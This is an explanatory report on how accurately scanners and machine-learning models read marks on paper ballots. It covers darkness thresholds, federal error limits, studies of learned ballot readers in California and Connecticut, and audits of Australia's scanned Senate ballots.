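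The real rate of misread digits is uncertain. In an official check of the first six preferences on 1,510 ballots, inspectors found four errors, which suggests a rate of about 0.04% per digit. Fifteen of the researchers' colleagues looked for their own 2019 ballots in the published data, and three each found one preference that differed from their notes. That implies a rate of about 0.13% if all the errors came from the digitisation. Allowing for the small samples, the two estimates together span 0.01% to 0.38%, which is below the error rate at which the Tasmanian seat changed hands.

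The study gives no reason to think that the wrong person took the seat, but it suggests that a digit reader with an error rate of 0.89% would almost certainly have produced the wrong winner without human checks. The simulations assume that errors in each digit or preference are independent. Real errors would cluster on ballots with bad handwriting, which could make the bias larger or smaller.

### Ballots with many numbers

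Ranked ballots are more likely to be misread partly because voters write more on them. Victoria had 82 Senate candidates in 2019, so a voter who numbered every box below the line wrote 155 digits. With an error rate of 0.1% per digit, a machine would misread at least one digit on 14% of such ballots (1 − 0.999^155). A ballot numbered only from 1 to 12 would have 15 digits and a 1.5% chance of at least one misread digit.

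The numbers on a ranked ballot also depend on each other. Reading a 3 as an 8 leaves a gap at 3 and may create a second 8. Depending on the rules, the ballot may lose every choice from the third on or become entirely invalid. On an American ballot with ovals for many offices, by contrast, a misread oval in the race for sheriff doesn't affect the vote for governor. Ranked-choice ballots with ovals have no digits to misread, but in some places the lower rankings can still be canceled if the machine wrongly detects an overvote.

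Random errors can also change results when parties win seats in proportion to their votes. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) includes simulations of Israel's 22nd Knesset election in which each ballot had a 1% chance of being misread. One in ten misread ballots became invalid, and the rest went to parties drawn at random. The seats were so finely balanced that errors at this rate were extremely likely to change the allocation. Such errors also put large parties at a disadvantage, since they have the most votes to lose but are no more likely than small parties to receive the misread ballots.

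### A fixed limit or one based on the margin

A fixed limit is practical because a lab can test a machine against it before anyone votes. The result doesn't depend on who is standing or how close the race is, and a manufacturer knows in advance what it has to achieve.

There is also a moral argument for a fixed limit. Foley (2007), in *The Analysis and Mitigation of Electoral Errors*, argued that wrongly excluding a citizen's vote violates that person's rights even if the same candidate wins. A standard based only on the margin would excuse a careless count in a landslide. Foley proposed a maximum of 100 errors per million votes, including eligible voters turned away and ineligible votes counted. He conceded that the number was somewhat arbitrary but thought having some limit mattered more, because without one nobody could tell whether a state was running its elections well.

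However, no fixed limit above zero can guarantee the right winner. Foley considered an election a statistical tie if the lead was smaller than the permitted number of errors. A court might settle such a tie by tossing a coin, ordering a new vote or leaving the result alone. He called an election "botched" if the lead was above the limit but smaller than the number of errors that nobody could correct. The invented election, with 350 errors and a lead of 200 in a million votes, would be botched if the ballots no longer existed. Officials can usually recover missed votes by recounting paper ballots.

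The sociologist Dalton Conley proposed rerunning any election with a margin below 1%. Schneier liked the idea but thought 1% was too high. Under that rule, Wisconsin would have had to repeat its 2016 presidential election, which Trump won by 0.76%, even though the recount barely changed his lead.

The argument for basing the limit on the margin is that what matters is whether errors could have put the wrong person in office. In *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count*, Blom, Stark and colleagues (2022) give the example of a race in which Alice leads Bob by 45% to 35%. Her lead is safe if errors affected fewer than 5% of ballots, since each ballot that moves from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes. Officials can ignore errors that helped Bob, because those can't have cost him the election.

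However, nobody knows the margin until after the first count, and the county has to buy its scanners before then. In Senate elections the margin may not be known even after the count, because there are too many possible elimination orders to compute it exactly. Researchers can search for small changes that would elect someone else, but they may miss smaller ones.

Blom and colleagues found that changing 9,341 votes in Victoria, or 0.24%, would have been enough to change the result there in the 2022 election. In the Northern Territory, the smallest change they found that would do this was 11% of votes. An error rate of 0.5% would therefore leave Victoria's result open to question but would probably be harmless in the Northern Territory. Australian law requires officials to compare a sample of Senate ballots with the digital records, but doesn't say how many errors are acceptable.

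The margin formula supports the Election Assistance Commission's claim that an error rate of 1 in 500,000 ballot positions is good enough for almost every election. A two-candidate contest with a million ballots has 2 million positions, so a machine at that limit would misread about four. Each misread position changes the lead by at most one vote, so only a lead of a few votes would be at risk. This assumes that the machine reads real voters' marks as accurately as the marks used in lab tests.

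A machine that misread 1 position in 10,000 would make about 200 errors in the same contest. Random errors would typically move the lead by about 14 votes, but if all 200 hurt A, they would wipe out her lead of 200. A single error rate from a lab test doesn't show whether errors are random or one-sided, but a lab could look for some causes of one-sided errors by reporting separate rates for different pens and styles of mark. If a scanner missed 1 in 1,000 ballpoint marks but only 1 in 100,000 felt-tip marks, officials would know to worry about a close race in which one candidate's supporters had mostly voted at home with their own pens.

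## How do today's scanners decide which marks are doubtful?

A scanner that detects marks by their darkness can miss a thin ballpoint line, even when the voter's choice is obvious. Some scanners therefore use two cutoffs. They count marks above the upper one, ignore marks below the lower one, and treat anything in between as doubtful.

### The two-threshold rule

Dominion Voting's *Dual Threshold Technology (Marginal Marks)*, a company leaflet, describes how this works on its scanners. (Dominion's equipment now goes by the name Liberty Vote, though the Georgia State Election Board (2026) still adds the old name in brackets.) After scanning both sides of the sheet, the software counts the pixels in the voter's mark and compares the count with two thresholds. If d is the dark share of the target, L the lower threshold and U the upper one, then

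- if d is at or above U, the mark is a vote
- if d is below L, the mark is not a vote
- if d is between L and U, the mark is doubtful, and the scanner flags the ballot

The default settings on the version Georgia used in 2020 were 12% and 35% for both polling-place and central scanners, according to *Curling et al v. Raffensperger et al* (2020), a U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia opinion in a lawsuit over the state's voting system.

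Georgia has since set its own limits. Under the Georgia State Election Board's *Definition of Vote* (2026), a scanner must count a mark that fills 20% or more of the target and ignore one that fills less than 10%. Marks from 10% up to 20% go to a vote review panel, which counts the vote if the voter's choice is clear "without question". The Board's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed to amend other parts of the rule but not these limits.

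The board adopted the limits by three votes to one in September 2020 (Fowler, 2020). The change narrowed the doubtful range from 23 percentage points to 10. Scanners now counted marks between 20% and 35% dark automatically instead of sending them to reviewers, and sent reviewers the marks between 10% and 12% dark that they had previously ignored. David Worley, a Democrat on the board, objected that any such thresholds would leave some clear votes uncounted.

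VotingWorks' *Reliably Detectable Marks* describes a much lower default cutoff, a single threshold of 7% with no doubtful range. At that setting, a half-filled oval or an X counts as a vote, but a light dot or a short line at the oval's edge does not. An election office can also switch on a second, lower threshold for marginal marks. People then review the marks between the two thresholds, so the office can raise the main one without losing fainter votes.

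Iowa's rule for Dominion scanners classifies marks that darken 5% to 24% of the target as ambiguous (Iowa Administrative Code, *Dominion Democracy Suite Voting Systems*, 2017). The table shows how each of these settings would classify three marks.

| Setting | Doubtful range | Mark 8% dark | Mark 15% dark | Mark 25% dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion default | 12% to 35% | Ignored | Doubtful | Doubtful |
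| Georgia | 10% to 20% | Ignored | Doubtful | Vote |
| Iowa, polling places | 5% to 24% | Doubtful | Doubtful | Vote |
| VotingWorks default | None | Vote | Vote | Vote |

A mark that covers 15% of the oval is doubtful under Dominion's defaults and Georgia's rule, but VotingWorks equipment counts it by default without human review. If an office using that equipment set the thresholds at 7% and 20%, the same mark would go to officials.

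The percentages are not strictly comparable between manufacturers. VotingWorks measures the ink after converting the image to black and white, which can darken or erase a grey pencil stroke, while Dominion counts pixels in a target area inside the oval. Two systems could therefore score the same mark differently, and a 7% threshold on one may be less lenient than it appears when compared with a 12% threshold on the other.

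VotingWorks also uses a darkness threshold for write-in votes in places where voters may write a name without filling in the oval. If ink covers more than 5% of the write-in area, the program shows the area to officials, since it can't read the name itself.

### Returning the ballot or sending it to officials

A polling-place scanner can give the voter a chance to clarify a doubtful mark. NIST's *Discussion Paper on Marginal Marks* (2006), a staff draft for the committee that advised on the federal guidelines, proposed that the scanner return the ballot and show which contest was unclear. The voter could then correct the ballot or submit it as it was. Correcting it would often require a fresh ballot, because erasures can cause new problems.

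The best use of a doubtful range is to let the voter clarify the mark, because only the voter knows for certain what it meant. Dominion promoted the feature for this reason, contrasting it with a recount board having to work out the voter's intent later.

But the scanner queries only marks it detects. If a mark falls below the lower threshold, the machine treats the oval as empty and the contest as an undervote, meaning the voter made fewer choices than allowed. People often skip contests on purpose, so officials may not want the scanner to query every undervote. Iowa tells officials to set scanners to accept undervoted ballots and query entirely blank ones. A voter who marks the whole ballot too faintly would get a warning, but one who makes a single faint mark among dark ones would not. The Georgia court described the same gap in that state's polling-place scanners.

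Officials scan postal ballots centrally, often in large batches. The voter isn't there to correct a doubtful mark, so someone else has to judge it. NIST's staff thought that flagging marks at a central scanner helped only if someone was going to examine each ballot. Otherwise, they preferred to turn the feature off and have the machine count every mark as either a vote or a non-vote.

Iowa's rule treats ballots scanned at polling places differently from those counted centrally. At a polling place, the scanner must query ambiguous marks and overvotes. In central counting, officials must set aside ballots that are blank, unreadable or have write-in votes. They must have the scanner accept overvotes, and the rule has no provision for ambiguous marks. A voter who makes a 15% mark in person gets a second chance, but nobody is required to look at the same mark on a postal ballot. If one candidate's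 supporters vote mostly by post, this difference can cause one-sided errors, the kind most likely to change a close result.

### Noise near a threshold

A scanner will not measure exactly the same darkness each time it reads a mark, because the sheet may feed at a slightly different angle, for example. Two scanners of the same model may also differ slightly in calibration. NIST's draft gave the example of a scanner with a single threshold of 25%, accurate to within 2 percentage points. Marks between 23% and 27% dark might count on one scanner and not on another, and a mark very close to the threshold might get different results from the same scanner.

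A scanner is as likely to count a mark exactly at the threshold as to miss it. Suppose a batch of ballots has 100 such marks. Two scans would each count about 50 of them but would disagree on about 50 individual marks. Their totals would typically differ by only about 7. A second machine count can therefore give a similar total while reading dozens of ballots differently.

With two thresholds, a small measuring error cannot turn a vote directly into a non-vote. In NIST's example, the thresholds are 30% and 10%, each accurate to within 2 points. The scanner will either count or flag a mark that is exactly 30% dark, because it would have to be wrong by 20 points to ignore it. NIST's staff concluded that the uncertainty at both ends of the doubtful range was "of no consequence".

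That seems too strong. It holds for a real vote near the upper threshold and for a smudge near the lower one, but the scanner can still ignore a real vote near the lower threshold or count a smudge near the upper one. Suppose a voter in Georgia makes a thin tick that is really 10.5% dark, and the scanner's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, which roughly matches NIST's margin of 2 points. About 31% of the time, the scanner will measure the tick as less than 10% dark and ignore the vote. In the other 69% of scans, the review panel will see the tick and can count it. A single threshold at 10% would lose this vote just as often. A smudge that is really 19.5% dark also has about a 31% chance of counting as a vote before any panel can dismiss it.

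Lowering the bottom threshold to 5% would protect the tick, but then a vote that was 5.5% dark would be in the same position. It would also send more smudges and hesitation marks to officials. NIST's staff expected detectable marks near the bottom of the range to be mostly accidents like these. If they were right, officials would have to review many accidental marks for each vote that a low threshold saves.

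### What darkness cannot show

Noise matters more because a stray mark can register as darker than a vote. Suppose an oval is 5 mm long and 3 mm high, with an area of about 11.8 square millimetres. A voter ticks it with a pen that draws a line 0.3 mm wide, and 3 mm of the line falls inside the oval. The tick covers 0.9 square millimetres, or 7.6% of the oval. Another voter rests a leaky pen in the oval and leaves a round blot 1.3 mm across, which covers 11.3%. Under Georgia's settings, the scanner would ignore the tick and send the blot to the review panel. A threshold low enough to count the tick would also count the blot.

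A voter who fills in an oval and then crosses it out has added ink, so the mark is at least as dark as an ordinary vote. Any threshold that accepts filled ovals will also accept this one, and the scanner won't flag it because it is far above the doubtful range.

Missed ticks and crosses were part of the dispute in the Georgia lawsuit. The plaintiffs produced five ballot images from Fulton County's August 2020 election in which voters had clearly marked a candidate but the scanner had recorded a "blank contest". The state argued that these voters had chosen to ignore the instructions. The court replied that under Georgia law a vote counts if the voter's choice is clear, even if the mark isn't the prescribed one. It also suggested that voters might have used ticks and crosses because Georgians had used them on paper ballots before 2002, and the state's rules still prescribed them for some hand-counted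 municipal elections.

A month before the opinion, the board had approved new ballot instructions that told voters not to use ticks or crosses, as Fowler reported. Clearer instructions should reduce the number of thin marks, but they don't help a scanner read the ones that remain. Under the board's rule, a clear mark also overrides the scanner's reading if a reviewer finds a discrepancy. But the scanner doesn't flag ticks below 10%, so reviewers have no reason to check them.

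A darkness score of 15% means that ink covers 15% of the target, not that the mark has a 15% chance of being a vote. To estimate that chance, someone would have to collect many marks with that score and check what share officials accepted as votes. The answer would depend on the voters as well as the scanner. Suppose officials accept thin ticks as votes and reject smudges. If a county had 900 ticks and 100 smudges that scored 15%, the chance that such a mark was a vote would be 90%. In a county with the same scanner but 100 of each, it would be 50%.

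The score is also a weak indicator of whether the machine's decision is right. A crossed-out oval can be 100% dark and still not be a vote. VotingWorks' match score is closer to a measure of confidence, but it concerns only whether the program has found the oval. To limit the chance of a misreading, an election office needs a score tied to how often readings are correct, like the probabilities on which researchers set thresholds for learned models.

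### Federal requirements for thresholds

VVSG 2.0 has several requirements on detecting marks but doesn't set a threshold. The Election Assistance Commission's *VVSG 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.3* (2023) lists what a test lab must check for some of them:

- Under 1.1.6-G, the system must be able to give election officials a report of its mark detection thresholds whenever they ask for one.
- Under 1.1.6-I, it must not read folds, flaws in the paper or insignificant marks inside a target as valid marks.
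- Under 1.1.6-J, it must treat marginal marks without bias, so it may not accept an ambiguous mark in one target and reject an identical one elsewhere on the same ballot.

The second requirement limits how low a manufacturer can set the threshold, since a fold can leave a dark line through an oval. Another requirement, 1.1.6-H, limits how high the threshold can be. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines Version 2.0 Test Assertions Version 1.0*, which used an older numbering, required scanners to detect a line 1 mm thick drawn with any of ten pencils, from HB to the very soft 9B. If that line ran the full length of the 5 mm oval, it would cover about 40% of the oval, enough to count under every setting in the table. A scanner could pass this check and still fail to count a thin ballpoint tick.

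The requirement on bias is hard to satisfy exactly, because if two identical marks lie right at a single threshold, noise will sometimes put them on opposite sides of it. A doubtful range wider than the noise avoids this, since the scanner would flag at least one of the marks instead of accepting one and rejecting the other. NIST's more cautious 2006 draft would have banned bias but only recommended repeatable readings, because nobody can make a scanner repeatable exactly at its threshold.

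Bias here means treating identical marks differently, for example because they are in different positions on the ballot. A scanner that ignores every thin tick is unbiased in this sense, so 1.1.6-J does not cover the one-sided errors that voters' marking habits can cause.

### Who sets the thresholds and who can see them

The manufacturer supplies default thresholds, which can be changed in the software used to prepare an election, such as the election management system on Dominion equipment. VotingWorks stores the thresholds in a settings file that officials load with the rest of the election's data. State rules may set the thresholds instead of leaving them to local officials, as in Georgia and Iowa, where the rules also make the numbers public.

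Where there is no such rule, a voter may have trouble finding out which thresholds a scanner uses. VVSG 2.0 requires access to the thresholds for election officials but not for the public. VotingWorks publishes its recommended setting, and officials can check the value on a particular scanner in that scanner's readiness report. The Georgia court took Dominion's defaults from an exhibit that the state's lawyers had filed. Voters can't learn from a published default which value their local election office chose.

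VVSG 2.0 requires manufacturers to specify valid, invalid and ambiguous marks, along with any settings that affect detection. NIST staff argued in 2006 that if a manufacturer could not specify this, its system was counting votes with a "mystery algorithm" and should not be certifiable.

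## How accurate are learned models at reading marked ovals?

Unlike a darkness threshold, a learned model can use the shape of the ink in an oval as well as the amount. Developers train the model on thousands of labelled ovals, adjusting its numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels. In tests on real ballots, the better models have misread between about 1 oval in 3,000 and 1 in 8,000, and simpler programs made more errors on the same ballots. Even the best model's error rate is far above the federal limit of 1 in 500,000.

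Early attempts used very little data. In 2009 Xiu and colleagues built a program that judged all the marks on a ballot together, assuming that a voter marks every oval in much the same way. They tested it on 730 marks, according to *Ballot Tabulation Using Deep Learning*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. Rules in Michigan and Colorado similarly direct officials to look at a voter's other marks, but most later models judge each oval separately. In 2015 Bajcsy and colleagues trained programs to sort marginal marks into types such as crosses and check marks. Their best program was right 94% of the time, but they deliberately left open whether each mark was a vote, so that figure doesn't measure how accurately it would count votes.

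### Humboldt and Pueblo

Barretto and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2021. They trained a model on 12 of the 17 page layouts in their Humboldt sample and tested it on the other five, which held 68,612 targets. The training and test ballots all came from one county and one election.

The model was a small convolutional neural network, a type of program that developers often use to classify images. It shrinks each target to 28 by 28 pixels and slides 25 filters across it. Each filter is a grid of nine weights that responds strongly where the pixels match a certain pattern, such as a short diagonal line, which could be part of an X. Two further layers combine these responses into a score z for each of seven classes of target. The network then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

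pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₇))

and chooses the class with the highest probability.

The team first tried networks with more layers, but these did much better on the training ovals than on new ones, a sign that they had memorised their examples. A network with one layer of filters did better. Marginal marks made up less than 3% of the targets, so a network could have high overall accuracy without identifying any of them. The team therefore tuned the one-layer network for F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the network's identifications that are right and recall R is the share of real cases it finds. This gave higher overall accuracy than tuning for accuracy.

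The team could not obtain a real scanner, so for comparison they wrote their own version of Dominion's two-threshold rule, with its default settings. Both programs worked from the same cropped ovals, so poor alignment affected both. The network had one advantage, since it used greyscale images, while the baseline, like Dominion's scanners, used black-and-white images.

The network misread 24 targets and the baseline misread 72. Both could also send a whole contest to officials for review. The network's program did so mainly when its combined confidence in the contest fell below 0.95. It sent 2.135% of targets to review, and the baseline sent 3.179%. These results hold only if officials read every reviewed target correctly. If they misread 1% of the 1,465 targets the network sent them, there would be about 15 more errors.

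Of the 72 targets that the baseline misread, the network read 26 correctly, sent 31 to human review and misread 15. More than half of its improvement on those targets came from sending them to review. It also sent 1,004 targets to review that the baseline had read correctly, but it correctly read 1,742 targets that the baseline had sent to review. It never misread a target that the baseline had read correctly.

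Better darkness thresholds would not have closed the gap with the network. The team searched for the best pair using the correct answers for these same ballots. Among the pairs that sent fewer targets to review than the network did, the most accurate was 8.1% and 13.2%, which would have misread about 95 targets. Exceeding the network's accuracy required thresholds of 1.7% and 99.8%, which would have sent 97% of contests to officials. This is strong evidence that darkness alone isn't enough to read these marks, even with the best thresholds.

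The Pueblo test asked whether a learned model would do any harm on ballots that scanners already read well. The team retrained the network, because the county's ovals and scans looked different, and compared its readings with the official record, which included officials' decisions on doubtful marks. On about 35,000 test targets, the two agreed every time, after the team allowed for overvotes in 36 contests and set aside 161 targets that their program had failed to extract. Those 161 are about 0.46% of the targets. (The paper gives the share set aside, overvotes included, as 0.0067%, which looks like a slip.)

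Perfect agreement on 35,000 targets means the error rate is probably below about 1 in 12,000, but only for ballots as tidy as these. Pueblo's data contained very few marginal marks, perhaps because the county had removed ballots with unusual marks to protect voters' privacy. Some faint marks may also be missing from the scans, which were black and white.

### Stanislaus and Merced

In 2023 Zhao and colleagues tried a different design on postal ballots from two other California counties, Stanislaus and Merced. Their program searches the whole cell around each choice, including the candidate's name, so it can find a cross drawn beside the oval. It roughly aligns the scan with a blank copy of the ballot, and a network then labels each pixel as mark or background. If the network finds a mark anywhere in the cell, the program counts a vote, so it can wrongly count an oval that a voter filled and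 then crossed out.

The team used a separate program to label the training ballots because tracing every mark by hand would have taken far too long. That program, which uses no learning, subtracts the blank ballot from the marked one and treats whatever is darker as ink. For the test ballots, an expert decided which cells held votes, and three others reviewed the decisions.

On 92,780 test targets, the subtraction program missed no votes but counted 73 that did not exist, some of them because of printing stains and half-erased marks. The learned model counted 2 false votes and missed 13 real ones, a total of 15 errors, or about 1 in 6,200. It was much more accurate than the subtraction program, which had labelled its training data, presumably because the labelling mistakes were too irregular for the network to learn.

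Only one ballot went to human review, because the alignment step had detected a scanning fault. The model made almost every other decision by itself, while the Humboldt network could refer doubtful contests for review. Zhao and colleagues objected that the Humboldt result depended heavily on treating every referred mark as correct. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that their own model is better, because the two teams used different ballots.

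One voter used a style of mark that appeared on no other ballot in the data, and the model missed all of those marks. The team therefore built two versions that compare the marked ballot with a blank one inside the network, and both found the unusual marks. Total errors fell from 15 to 12 in the first version and 13 in the second, but these improvements could easily be luck, especially as the team compared all the versions on the same test ballots. Missed votes fell from 13 to 8 in the first version and 6 in the second, but false votes rose from 2 to 4 and 7, respectively.

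Despite the large number of targets, the test covered only one ballot layout per county, and nearly all the targets came from Merced ballots, which had 13 targets each. The original model's error rate was about 1 in 7,500 in Merced but 1 in 940 in Stanislaus, where it made 3 errors in 2,820 targets. A single voter with odd handwriting could have caused all three, so it's hard to know what rate to expect in a third county.

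The team trained the model mainly on Stanislaus ballots and then adjusted it with 200 from Merced. They recommend a similar adjustment for each new type of ballot. That might improve accuracy, but it would also change the model's weights after a test lab had approved them.

This research was part of Bubble Aid, a $1.2 million project that the US National Science Foundation funded from October 2022 to September 2026. *MarkMatch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the project, describes a program that looks for marks that the same person made on different ballots, to help investigate ballot stuffing. The paper gives no figures for counting votes.

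### Artificial marks from Connecticut

Researchers in Connecticut and Rhode Island have published several newer results while studying how an attacker might fool a learned ballot reader. They first had to measure how well various models read ovals that nobody had tampered with.

The first data set, the UConn Voter Center's *Voting Bubbles with Swatches*, contains 35,429 blank ovals and 7,250 that people had filled in. It also has 423,703 artificial "swatches", which are patches of random noise with a darkness close to the threshold at which an optical scanner reads an oval as filled instead of blank. A scanner supplied all the labels.

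Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained six models on these images. Several read plain ovals perfectly or almost perfectly, but on the full set, including swatches, the best model agreed with the scanner only 93.6% of the time. That figure isn't very informative about elections, because swatches look nothing like voters' marks and their labels record only whether one scanner put them above or below a threshold. A scanner can read the same swatch differently from one scan to the next, so a model that disagrees with the label has not necessarily misread the swatch.

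Including swatches in training made the simplest model, a linear classifier, worse at reading plain ovals. It read every plain oval correctly when the team trained it on plain ovals alone, but misread about 8% of them after training that included swatches. A manufacturer that adds difficult examples to fix one kind of error therefore needs to check that the model can still read ordinary marks.

Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, used more realistic artificial marks: ticks, crosses, pen rests and two kinds of scribble. People labelled these by hand. The validation set, which the team kept out of training, had 10,652 images: 7,137 plain ovals and 703 marks of each artificial type. Three of the four models read all the plain ovals correctly. The two best models on the whole set, ResNet-20 and VGG-16,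 each scored 99.72%, with 30 errors (28 crosses and 2 ticks).

The training examples mattered more than model size. When the team trained the same four models on plain ovals only, none scored above 92.5% on the whole set. The largest model, with almost 57 million weights, made 42 errors, while ResNet-20, with about 568,000, made 30. ResNet-20 had read every training image correctly, including the crosses, so its errors on new crosses suggest that it needed more varied examples rather than more weights.

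Kamal and colleagues' best models misread 4% of computer-generated crosses, and real voters' crosses probably vary more. Their conclusion that learned models can accurately assess voters' intent even from marginal marks therefore seems too optimistic.

On the other hand, the 99.72% figure may understate the models' accuracy on ordinary ballots, because a third of the images were artificial marginal marks. In the Humboldt sample, only 1,115 of 149,394 targets contained an X and 93 contained a check mark. If ResNet-20 misread these at the same rates as the artificial ones and made no other errors, it would misread about 45 targets, or 1 in 3,300, which is close to the Humboldt network's result.

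But the sample also included 316 ovals that voters had filled and then crossed out, a type of mark missing from the Connecticut set. A model that can label ovals only "blank" or "filled" would probably label most of these "filled". If it counted all 316 as votes and none of them should have counted, its error rate would rise to about 1 in 410. A model's error rate on a test set can therefore be lower or higher than it would be in an election, depending on which marks the set includes.

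Printing and scanning can cause errors even on plain ovals. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 1,000 plain ovals that the models had read correctly on screen. After a program cleaned up the scans, the models read between 97.2% and 99.4% of them correctly. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of eight models, in which seven read all 1,000 ovals correctly and VGG-16 read 98.3% correctly. Both teams used the same models of printer and scanner, so something else in their procedures must explain most of the difference. Testing a machine learning model alone isn't enough to predict how a complete voting system will perform.

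Two of the eight models compare parts of an oval with stored examples, so a person can see which resemblances led to a decision. On the full validation set of 10,652 images, they made 44 and 49 errors, compared with 30 for the two best models. The extra errors may be acceptable if the reader is easier to explain, given NIST staff's concern about "mystery algorithms". None of these studies tested a general-purpose vision-language model, the kind that can answer questions about pictures, so the error rates may not apply to one.

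### Comparison with the federal limit

The table compares the main results with the federal limit.

| Reader and images | Targets | Errors | Error rate | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness thresholds, Humboldt | 68,612 | 72 | 1 in 953 | 525 |
| Small network, Humboldt | 68,612 | 24 | 1 in 2,859 | 175 |
| Subtraction program, Stanislaus and Merced | 92,780 | 73 | 1 in 1,271 | 393 |
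| Learned model, Stanislaus and Merced | 92,780 | 15 | 1 in 6,185 | 81 |
| Best learned version, Stanislaus and Merced | 92,780 | 12 | 1 in 7,732 | 65 |
| ResNet-20 or VGG-16, Connecticut | 10,652 | 30 | 1 in 355 | 1,408 |

These differences would matter in an election. The average Pueblo ballot has 86 targets. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1 in 2,859 would cause at least one misreading on about 1 in 34 ballots of that length, compared with about 1 in 90 at the lowest error rate in the table.

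The ratios of 65 and 175 don't measure how much worse learned models are than certified scanners, because the error rates come from different kinds of tests. Test labs judge a scanner only against the manufacturer's specification, which may exclude thin X's. The California studies used whatever marks voters had made and counted a missed X as an error if the voter's choice was clear.

NIST once commissioned work on more realistic test marks. In *Analysis of Ballot Markings*, Trachtenberg (2012) reported scanning more than 300,000 ballots at three election offices and analysing the marks on them. The aim was to produce a standard set of marks like those voters make. VVSG 2.0 still does not require such a set.

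The conventional programs in these studies exceeded the limit by more than the learned models did. The Humboldt baseline applied the same kind of rule as federally certified scanners, and its error rate was 525 times the limit. However, it was the researchers' own imitation of a Dominion scanner, and a real one might do better or worse. They thought their version might be more capable than some scanners in use because it examined a fairly large area around each oval. If so, certified scanners probably also misread real voters' marks far more often than 1 in 500,000.

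The test sets are also too small to show that a model meets the limit. Even a perfect score on all 92,780 targets from Stanislaus and Merced would show only that the error rate was probably below 1 in 31,000. But a small test can show that a model fails. A model with an error rate at the limit would average 0.14 errors on the Humboldt targets, so chance cannot plausibly explain 24 errors. The exact error rates are less certain. If errors are independent, 12 errors in 92,780 targets are consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 4,400, and clustering on a few voters' ballots would widen that range.

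Showing with 95% confidence that a model meets the limit would take 1.5 million targets read without an error. That is about 17,000 Pueblo ballots, and the county had 89,098 in the election the researchers studied, so finding enough ballots should be easier than labelling them. If people mislabelled 1 target in 100,000, they would introduce about 15 false errors into a test that allows none. People could recheck only the targets where the model and the label disagree, which would be quick but would miss any target that the model and the labeller had misread in the same way.

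No study here tested a certified scanner and a learned model on the same large set of ballots with many marginal marks, so the fairest comparison available is with the simpler programs in the same studies. At Humboldt, the learned model made two-thirds fewer misreadings than the simpler program and needed less human review. In Stanislaus and Merced, it made about four-fifths fewer, but it missed some real votes, while the simpler program missed none.

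### Use in American elections

Acharya and colleagues describe machine learning as proposed for American elections but not yet "fully integrated" into them. That wording does not rule out partial use, and manufacturers' methods are not always easy to find out. In 2025, Mahmood and colleagues noted that details of how new systems classify marks were not yet available because no manufacturer had a system certified to VVSG 2.0. Hart InterCivic has had one since July of that year. The reading methods that Dominion and VotingWorks have described use darkness thresholds.

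Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Barretto and colleagues estimated that a fast central scanner would need to classify at most 1,280 targets a second, and their network classified all 68,612 test targets in under a second on an ordinary laptop. They suggested that each manufacturer could train a model once for its own ovals and scanners, then install it as a software update.

Getting suitable training data may be harder. The Humboldt network performed poorly on some X's, and its developers asked election offices to release more scans because they needed many more examples of X's, check marks and crossed-out ovals. If counties withhold ballots with unusual marks to protect privacy, as Pueblo may have done, researchers will lack the examples they most need. Artificial marks avoid the privacy problem, but a manufacturer would still need real ones to test whether its model could read voters'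 marks.

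## What happened where machines read handwriting or stamps in real elections?

Australia, South Korea and Japan use machines to read ballots that voters number, stamp or write names on. In all three, people also look at the ballots that the machine read without difficulty. Indonesia used software to read handwritten vote totals, not ballots, and published many wrong readings before officials corrected them.

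### Australia's Senate

Australia has scanned its Senate ballots since 2016. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Central Senate Scrutiny* (2024) describes the process. Software reads the handwritten numbers from the scan and sends any ballot with unknown preferences or unusual marks to a human operator. A second operator then types in all the preferences on every ballot, without seeing the earlier reading. If the two versions differ, the commission's staff decide which is right. Scrutineers, the observers whom candidates appoint, can watch and challenge a decision.

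Having a person type in every ballot that the software reads catches most errors by either one. Suppose the software misreads 1% of digits and the typist 0.5%, independently, and every wrong digit is equally likely. Both will enter the same wrong digit about once in 180,000 digits, or on about one in 30,000 ballots with six digits each. Their readings will differ on about 9% of ballots, which officials will have to settle.

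After the 2016 election, the commission told government auditors that it did not know how many times the two readings had differed, according to SBS News' *Damning report finds AEC bungled security in 2016 election, costing millions*. Vanessa Teague, a researcher on electronic voting, called this the most basic question anyone could ask about the system. Without that number, nobody outside the commission could work out the rejection rate or how much the human entry improved accuracy. SBS News also reported that one scrutineer complained to a parliamentary inquiry that the process went too fast to follow.

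### The Senate audits

Since 2021, Australian law has required a sample of Senate ballots to be checked against the digital records. The sample must have at least 5,000 ballots when the Senate and lower house elections are held together. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *ABS Advice to AEC on sampling methodology* reports that a check of the 2019 election found no scanning errors in 1,368 ballots and put the share of ballots with errors in the data at 0.45%.

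The rate has hardly changed since. Axiom Associates, the consultancy that ran the first audit under the new law, put it at about 0.45% for 2022 in a draft of its *External statistical assurance of the Senate ballot papers* (2022). For 2025, the Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate ballot paper sampling outcomes statement* (2025) gives 0.44% (95% confidence interval 0.33% to 0.58%), or about 72,000 of the 16.4 million ballots.

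Both audits compared each ballot with its scanned image, then with the recorded preferences. The table shows the errors they found, which the auditors call exceptions.

| Type of exception | 2022 (10,103 ballots) | 2025 (11,408 ballots) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or faulty image | 7 | 7 |
| Valid vote recorded as invalid | 9 | 4 |
| List of preferences cut short | 15 | 16 |
| Too many preferences recorded | 3 | 6 |
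| Invalid vote recorded as valid | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong set of preferences used | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong data with no effect on the count | Not included | 9 |

The two totals, 40 and 44, cover different things. The 2025 total of 44 includes nine data errors that made no difference to the count and four damaged ballots that the scanner could not take, although staff had recorded their preferences correctly. Without those 13, the 2025 total is 31. The process may therefore have become more accurate between the two elections, though a difference of this size could be chance.

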